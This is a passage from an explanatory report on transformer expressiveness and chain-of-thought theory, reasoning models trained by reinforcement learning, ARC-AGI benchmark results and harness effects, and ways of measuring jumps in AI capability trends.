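The theorem can't explain that gap, because a string of 300 random letters contains about 1,400 bits and a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits. The recurrent networks had enough memory but were slow to learn to use it, or never did. Accuracy also seemed to jump during training, which Jelassi and colleagues attribute to scoring whole strings and plotting the results on a logarithmic axis. The curves were smoother when they scored individual letters.

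Changing when the networks received a query gave better evidence that memory matters. The query was a short sequence that they had to find in a text, and they then had to output what came after it. Recurrent networks did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the query came after the text, but handled longer texts perfectly when it came first, because they then had to remember only the query.

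The difference also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia Transformers of similar size, trained on the same data. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. But the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, at looking up a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries.

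Attention isn't better at everything. Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs tracked a small changing state over long sequences more reliably than Transformers did.

### How much attention retrieval needs

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that a recurrent network can't make up for its limited memory in retrieval tasks by writing out its reasoning. Suppose one person runs the network on a text and passes only its final state to a second person, who asks about any position in the text. The second person can let the network write as many steps as they like, but each step depends only on the state and the question. If the state has far fewer bits than the text, it can't preserve all of the text, and more reasoning steps can't recover what is missing.

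The same limit applies to tasks that don't look like retrieval. One is deciding from a list of links whether a network of points is a tree, meaning exactly one path joins any two points. Wen and colleagues attach each point in a row to one of two hubs, then add a link between two neighbours in the row. If the neighbours belong to different hubs, the link joins the two halves into a tree. If they share a hub, it closes a loop. The last link could join any two neighbours, so the model has to store how the points divide between the hubs. A Transformer of fixed size can solve the task by writing out a tour of the network.

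Wen and colleagues prove that the limit disappears if the recurrent network can search its own text for patterns, or if a single attention layer follows the recurrent layers. With either addition and enough written steps, the network can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length.

They tested this on the tree task with models of 0.5 to 2 million parameters. Without written steps, neither Mamba nor the Transformer learned the task. Both improved with steps, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the number of points rose from 16 to 64. Adding one attention layer to Mamba raised its accuracy to the Transformer's level.

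Larger language models showed a similar pattern on 350 questions that all of them could answer from two Wikipedia paragraphs. When Wen and colleagues mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, a Mamba model lost the most accuracy, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. Every model's accuracy stayed stable when the two relevant paragraphs always came last, so the length of the text did not cause the losses.

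According to these results, exact recall from long texts comes from attention itself rather than the whole Transformer. The results explain less about why early translation systems did badly on long sentences. At 16 bits per token, a 50-token sentence takes 800 bits, which fits in 25 numbers of 32 bits each. Those systems had much larger states, so they probably failed to learn how to use them.

### Why some tasks need many steps in a row

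For chain-of-thought prompting, the relevant limit is the number of operations a network can do one after another. Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A, B, C, D, E, and someone repeatedly swaps two cups. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third gives B, C, A, D, E. The same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B, D, E.

Following 64 swaps one at a time takes 64 steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while a given Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Counting the swaps is easier because their order doesn't matter, so one operation that reads the whole input can do it.

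With a chain of thought, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time.

Researchers describe these limits by comparing Transformers with circuits of simple logic gates, in which the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They group problems into classes by the kind of circuit or program needed to solve them.

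| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, each reading any number of inputs | Is there a 1 anywhere in the input? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | What order are the five cups in? |
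| L | A program whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Where does a path lead if every point has one exit? |
| P | A program that runs in polynomial time | Does a set of linear equations have a solution? |

TC⁰ contains AC⁰, and NC¹ contains TC⁰. Most researchers think NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, because every other problem in the class can be rewritten as one of this type. If circuits of fixed depth could track five cups through sequences of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same. Circuits of fixed depth can track four cups.

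### What written steps add

According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place Transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as conjectured, no such Transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps, however well it is trained.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyze how the number of written steps affects which problems a Transformer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal cite an earlier result by Feng and colleagues (2023), who showed that a chain of thought lets Transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Transformers probably can't solve that problem without a chain of thought.

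| Steps for an input of *n* tokens | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues, constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Within L | Within AC⁰ |
| About *n* | Includes tracking the cups | Includes tracking the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P | All circuits of polynomial size |

Li and colleagues prove the results in the lower rows by having each written token record the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward layer computes the output. A chain of *T* steps can therefore imitate any circuit with *T* gates.

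A very short chain of reasoning steps adds little to what a model can compute. For 1,000 input tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about ten. If each written token is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel. With 1,000 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, too many to check this way.

All these results assume a fixed number of layers and an input that grows without limit, but their other assumptions differ. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. To show what written reasoning steps make possible, they also use an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches, and they slightly alter the masking and normalisation. Their upper limits don't need these changes.

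Li and colleagues keep the precision constant and round after every operation, as real hardware does. But they allow different parameters for each input length, and the network's width grows with the logarithm of the length. With constant precision and no written steps, a Transformer can't even tell whether a long input has an odd number of 1s, and the proof of this doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

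### Scores at chance without the chain

A proof that a task lies outside TC⁰ shows only that a shallow (fixed-depth) circuit must fail on some inputs. The circuit could still be right 99% of the time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the best average accuracy any shallow circuit can reach.

Their hardest task is to find the combined effect of a random sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. For long enough sequences, no shallow circuit can beat the guessing rate of 1 in 60 by more than a negligible amount. This result assumes a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length.

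The same limit applies if a model samples its answer from its output probabilities, so the average probability it gives to the right answer can't rise meaningfully above 1 in 60. That average is a continuous metric, so unlike in the copying example, continuous scoring doesn't make improvement on this task gradual.

He and colleagues trained small Transformers on the task. With written steps, the models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished steps with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, close to the guessing rate of 1.7%.

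They also trained models to answer without steps, giving them the correct running result at every position during training. Models with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. On sequences of 64 rearrangements, accuracy collapsed with four layers but was 89% with eight, so a plot of accuracy against depth at that length would show a jump. A test that mixed many lengths would show a steadier rise.

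### How many steps a task needs

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers know few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves several for a simplified Transformer in which each attention head reads only the best-matching position.

One task Amiri and colleagues study is parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The obvious chain of thought writes the parity so far after each bit, so it has as many steps as there are bits. They prove that no chain that solves the task can be much shorter. If it were, some of the input bits could be fixed so that every attention head attends only to them. The chain and the answer would then be the same whatever the remaining bits were. But changing any one of the remaining bits changes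 the parity, so the answer would sometimes be wrong.

They also prove that multiplication and finding a median need a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length. For deciding whether one point in a network leads to another, *Reasoning about Reasoning* gives their bound as the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points, which is roughly the length of the network's description.

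A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads its input. In Amiri and colleagues' model, tasks that such a machine can do need either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the input.

These bounds don't rely on any conjecture, but they depend on the simplified attention. Ordinary attention can count 1s by averaging over many positions, and with enough precision it can compute parity without written steps.

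Longer chains are not always better, even when a problem requires a minimum length. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a 2026 finding that longer chains tend to go with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific problems.

### What training finds

Parity also illustrates the difference between what a network can compute and what it can learn. Although suitable parameters exist, Transformers trained without intermediate steps usually fail on long strings. Amiri and colleagues, citing Hahn and Rofin (2024), attribute this to parity's high sensitivity. Every bit affects the answer, so the parameters must be so exact that even a small change ruins the result, and training rarely finds them. With intermediate steps, each prediction depends on only a few tokens, and the parameters no longer have to be so exact.

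Amiri and colleagues trained Transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the parity after every bit, every second bit or every third bit, but failed when the gaps were longer. Writing dots instead of parities helped much less, even when there were far more dots than input bits.

He and his colleagues saw a similar failure on another task with 60 possible answers. A shallow circuit can solve it perfectly, but their models without written reasoning steps got only 25% right on sequences of length 128. A model would get that score if it worked out the part of the answer that depends only on counting, then guessed the rest.

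A large gain from written steps is therefore not evidence that the task was impossible without them. The steps might instead have made the task easier to learn. Each step also gives the model another correct answer to learn from during training.

Li and colleagues tested this last explanation by training some models to predict every intermediate result without letting them read the earlier ones. Only models that could read their own steps did well on rearrangements of five objects. On addition that wraps around at seven, even models with few layers managed moderately long inputs without reading earlier results. The theory predicts this difference, since order matters for the rearrangements but not for the sums.

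### From theorems to benchmarks

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. For any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. Most of the results on serial tasks also depend on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the limit on tracking cups would disappear.

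School word problems are probably well within what a transformer can compute in one pass. The grocery bill that PaLM got wrong at 62 billion parameters requires one percentage and three additions, and multiplication and addition are both in TC⁰. An eight-layer network can follow about 110 rearrangements in one pass, so a large language model should have enough layers for four operations. PaLM's answer-only score on multi-step arithmetic also rose from 7% to 42% with scale, which suggests that the task was possible in one pass but the smaller model hadn't learned to do it.

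He and colleagues claim that their results on larger models match the theory exactly, but those results are ambiguous in the same way. They described the rearrangement task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even on sequences of four. The models did equally badly on two tasks that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. A limit on serial computation can't explain those failures, so it may not explain the failures on the rearrangement task either. With a chain of thought, the best model still got only 62% right on sequences of four and 29% on sequences of eight.

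On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models clearly depend on what they write. But nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on MATH-500. These models had also learned to answer after a long chain of thought, so they may be unusually bad at answering without one.

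The proofs also don't explain why chain-of-thought prompting helped large models in 2022 but not small ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, written steps helped most in networks with few layers, because those networks could do the least in a single pass. Li and colleagues trained each network on the correct steps for its task, but the 2022 models had to work out the steps from a prompt. The proofs don't establish how large a model must be to do that.

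## Reasoning models and other recent jumps in released systems

Written steps help only if the model writes the right ones, and a prompt mostly brings out steps the model already tends to write. In 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to change which steps a model writes. The resulting reasoning models account for some of the largest score increases of recent years, but their developers often made several other changes at the same time.

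### From a prompt to a trained behaviour

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, which rarely includes the writer's false starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains of thought on problems with known answers, so nobody has to write out the correct steps. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and has published little about how it trained it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, from the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, describes o1 as "let's think step by step" applied in training as well as in use. DeepSeek gave far more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its method has the model write a group of answers to each problem and gives answer *i*, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

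$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

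If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. A group of eight contains at least one right answer 94% of the time if the model's success rate is 30%, but less than 1% of the time if it is one in 1,000. Progress on a hard problem can therefore be very slow until the model starts to succeed, and then speed up because each success makes the next more likely. The method also depends on the model already getting a right answer occasionally, which matters for whether this training creates new abilities.

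### o1 and R1 on competition mathematics

The best-known early results come from the AIME, an exam of 15 problems for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* compares o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 exams. The table adds the figures DeepSeek reported in January 2025, including those for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | One answer per problem | Several answers per problem |
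|---|---:|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | |
| o1 | 74% | 83% with a vote among 64, 93% with the best of 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% with a vote among 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat version | 39.2% | |
| R1 | 79.8% | |

OpenAI reached 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers to each problem. This took about 1,000 times as much text per problem and added 19 points to the 74% that o1 scored with one answer. The increase from 12% to 74% needed no extra samples, though o1 writes a long chain of thought for each answer. OpenAI also charged $60 per million output tokens for the preview version of o1, six times its price for GPT-4o, and billed users for the hidden reasoning.

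*OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an Understanding AI newsletter article from the time, ranked o1 far above every other model on the market and credited reinforcement learning. The AIME scores alone can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because outsiders don't know what else differed between o1 and GPT-4o.

R1-Zero is a better test because pre-training and architecture were the same before and after. DeepSeek started from the finished base model of DeepSeek-V3 and used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The base model had not been trained to answer questions, which probably caused some of its failures. The chat version is a stronger baseline at 39.2%, but it may be too strong because DeepSeek had fine-tuned it partly on examples from an R1 model. The estimated gain from reinforcement learning is 32 or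 55 points, depending on the baseline.

In DeepSeek's plot, R1-Zero's AIME score climbs fairly steadily over thousands of training steps. The public saw a jump because DeepSeek released only the finished model.

Training R1 itself took more stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. In a version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek estimated that training R1 from the V3 base model cost about $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million it had estimated for V3.

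OpenAI wrote in 2024 that GSM8K and MATH, an older set of competition problems, no longer separated the best models. The AIME soon stopped separating them too. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved every problem on that year's exams.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the unfamiliar rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%, and the full version of o1 around 30%. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

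At the higher compute setting, the model used 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher. ARC Prize first estimated that the lower setting cost about $20 per puzzle, which implies more than $3,000 for the higher one. It later raised both estimates roughly tenfold, assuming the model cost as much to run as o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model.

The preview already scored 75.7% with six samples, so taking more samples explains little of the jump. Training data complicates the comparison more, because OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but the earlier OpenAI models in the comparison had not been specially trained on them.

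The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different, smaller model that had not been trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize reported that month that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium score was still more than 20 points above o1's, but that gain was less than half of what the December announcement had suggested.

ARC-AGI-1 no longer distinguishes between leading models. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries tied for the top score of 98.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored under 3%, the best model reached 95.8%.

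### What the change was worth in compute

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1. They based the estimate on three benchmarks: GPQA (difficult science questions), MATH, and a mock version of the AIME.

They converted o1's lead into this compute-equivalent gain using the tendency of benchmark scores to rise with pre-training compute. But the factor of ten includes any other improvement between GPT-4o and o1, and it leaves out the compute that o1 uses to write its answers. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raises this second problem for such estimates in general, saying that if developers can substitute compute at the time of use for training compute, it may not be fair to compare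 a model that uses little compute to answer with one that uses a lot.

The choice of benchmarks probably raises the estimate too, because a program can check answers to mathematics and science questions, which suits reinforcement learning. But the gains extended beyond mathematics. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, though some of the margins may have been small.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises the finding as an improvement as big as the Transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. That fits Ho and colleagues' estimate of a factor of 7.2 for the Transformer, which they based on historical records, but not Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 for 2023.

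### New ability or greater reliability

A model that goes from 15% to 71% on an exam may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now consistently solve problems that it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

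A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over all its problems.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Before training, a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 70 problems and can't solve the other 30. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 of those 70 and can no longer solve the other ten.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training | Difference, in points |
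|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14.0% | 54.0% | +40.0 |
| 4 | 41.3% | 60.0% | +18.7 |
| 8 | 58.3% | 60.0% | +1.7 |
| 64 | 70.0% | 60.0% | −10.0 |

Training nearly quadrupled the score for a single attempt, yet the trained model can solve fewer of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several families of real models, which they tested on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them as *k* grew, up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the chains that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce,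 and narrows the range of problems it can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains did widen that range.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked some of the chains by hand and found valid reasoning behind some correct answers to hard problems. Their programming results are also harder to explain by luck, since a random program will almost never pass a set of tests.

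*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. On this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on the AIME at every *k*. The researchers used another language model to judge the chains, so the result depends on how well that model recognises faulty reasoning.

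A team at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon or covered too few kinds of task. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the base model failed on every attempt. Training helped most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the base model was already good, pass@k at high *k* stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

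In these studies, nobody knows exactly what the base model had already learned. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) avoids this problem by inventing functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names. The researchers first taught a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then handle longer combinations than any it had trained on, which it couldn't do after reinforcement learning on single functions or after fine-tuning on correct solutions to the combined problems. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, though the experiment doesn't show how often that happens in models like o1.

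Other results suggest that much of the gain on popular benchmarks requires no new skill. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded answers at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model already had. Random rewards mostly didn't improve models from other families. Another team later found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that it had seen them in pre-training.

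The evidence so far suggests that the early gains in competition mathematics are mostly gains in reliability. But the difference between reliability and ability gets smaller as tasks get longer. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, any mistake makes the answer wrong, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%. The chance of solving the whole problem then rises from 0.5% to 61%. Measured by pass@k with 1,000 attempts, the original model could already solve the problem, because at least one attempt would almost certainly succeed. But for a user who gets one answer and can't check it, the trained model can do something the original couldn't.

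### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned to reconsider its own work without being taught to. In the example it published, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", calls this an "aha moment" and starts again. Its chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek added that the word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

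Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour before reinforcement learning. When given mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote phrases such as "aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. So did other base models, including several from the Qwen family. Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers with explicit self-reflection were not reliably more accurate than those without it.

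Liu and colleagues traced some of the growth in length to the training formula, so a longer chain is not by itself a sign of deeper thought. DeepSeek's method divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, wrong answers grew less and accuracy did not suffer.

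The sharp rise in the model's use of "wait" may still be a real change in its behaviour, but it comes from a single training run, and the frequency of a word is a poor measure of an ability. Berti and colleagues describe a different change in reasoning models, from getting procedures right to planning a strategy. That would be a better candidate for a new ability if researchers could show that the planning, and not just the wording, changes which problems the model can solve.

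### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters. It scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some commercial reasoning models thousands of times larger. Sapient credited the model's brain-inspired architecture, in which one module plans slowly while another computes quickly, and people shared the result as a breakthrough in network design.

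ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* in August. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The 32% was still impressive for such a small network, so ARC Prize removed or replaced HRM's components one at a time to find the cause.

When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original without any tuning. The refinement loop, in which the model repeatedly takes its answer back in as input and improves it, mattered much more. A single refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight roughly doubled the score. Much of this benefit came from using the loop during training.

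The training data mattered too. Sapient had trained the network on other puzzles as well as the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the test puzzles' solutions. When ARC Prize left out the other puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from learning the particular puzzles in the test rather than from general reasoning skill.

A later paper, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), supports this analysis. It dropped the hierarchy, kept the repeated refinement, and reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with a model of 7 million parameters. The jump Sapient reported was real, but the hierarchy contributed little to it.

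### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to a model and returns its responses. It matters most in ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so a model that wastes actions earns less for completing a level.

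In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

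OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard set-up without provider-specific features so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface with fewer features.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on its semi-private games:

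| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The Provider Adapter was better and cheaper at every setting. The effect resembles older results on chain of thought, in which written steps helped only when the model could read them before answering. But it isn't clear that the hidden reasoning made the difference, because Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports a score with only one of the two features on.

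Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and says that TNW had made the same comparison. ARC Prize's results page still lists both figures in one column.

TNW's headline goes too far the other way. With the Standard harness, the score rose by 55 points from Sol to Astra. With the provider's features, it rose from 38% to almost 100%, although the 38% is from the public games and the higher score is from the semi-private ones. Switching harness added 36 points for Astra at maximum effort. The new model therefore made a bigger difference than the harness, whichever is changed first.

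ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Beyond the headline score, it reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they could do so efficiently. Scores on a single game are therefore close to all-or-nothing, even though the metric gives partial credit.

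Other developers reached similar scores within weeks. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Some other new models remained far behind, including a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't tell how much of this gap, which looks like a threshold, comes from the models unless they know the harness behind each score. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and changing its harness roughly tripled its score on the public games.

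TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 on 17 November, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. GPT-6 was already listed at 99.95%, so the benchmark had almost no room to show improvement. On a separate coding index, the new model scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and some users complained that it looped through the same steps on long tasks.

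## Whether the innovations show up in long-run capability trends

Telling whether AI progress as a whole has sped up requires a measure that covers several years and a way to distinguish a jump from ordinary variation around the trend. A benchmark isn't enough if the best models reach its ceiling within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a method that this research group developed for the history of technology, including ships and cotton gins. The researchers first decide whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. They calculate its rate *r*, the average progress per year between two earlier points, then convert the latest gain into years at that rate and subtract the years that actually passed:

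$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}})$$

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large. A researcher also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

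AI Impacts (2015) examined 37 technological trends and found ten clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five equal to between ten and a hundred years. It chose trends it expected to contain jumps, so these counts are at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

The same calculation works for reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score before reasoning models was 132.3, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December, 0.57 years later. This comparison leaves out the two smaller or earlier versions of o1 from September, so that the whole step to reasoning models is measured as one jump.

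Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the record rose by about 5.5 points a year. At that rate, o1's ten-point gain would have taken 1.8 years, which makes the jump about 1.3 years. If the earlier trend starts with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead, the jump is 1.0 years. With the slope Epoch AI fitted to its early data, it is only 0.6 years.

None of these comes near AI Impacts' minimum of ten years. But that minimum is very high for an index whose data cover only four years, and a year's progress in one step would still matter to anyone planning for the next model.

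### How false jumps arise

By the same rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro was a bigger jump than o1. GPT-4o scored only 2.5 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier. Eleven days after GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored another four points higher, a gain that would have taken 1.8 years at the earlier rate. But Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals run from about 118 to 131 for GPT-4o and from 125 to 134 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so much of the jump could be measurement error. With so few record-setting models, one score that is slightly too low can make the earlier trend look flat and the next improvement look like a sudden jump.

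A newly created benchmark can have a similar effect. Designers usually pick tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero. For an index of mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI models the chance of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

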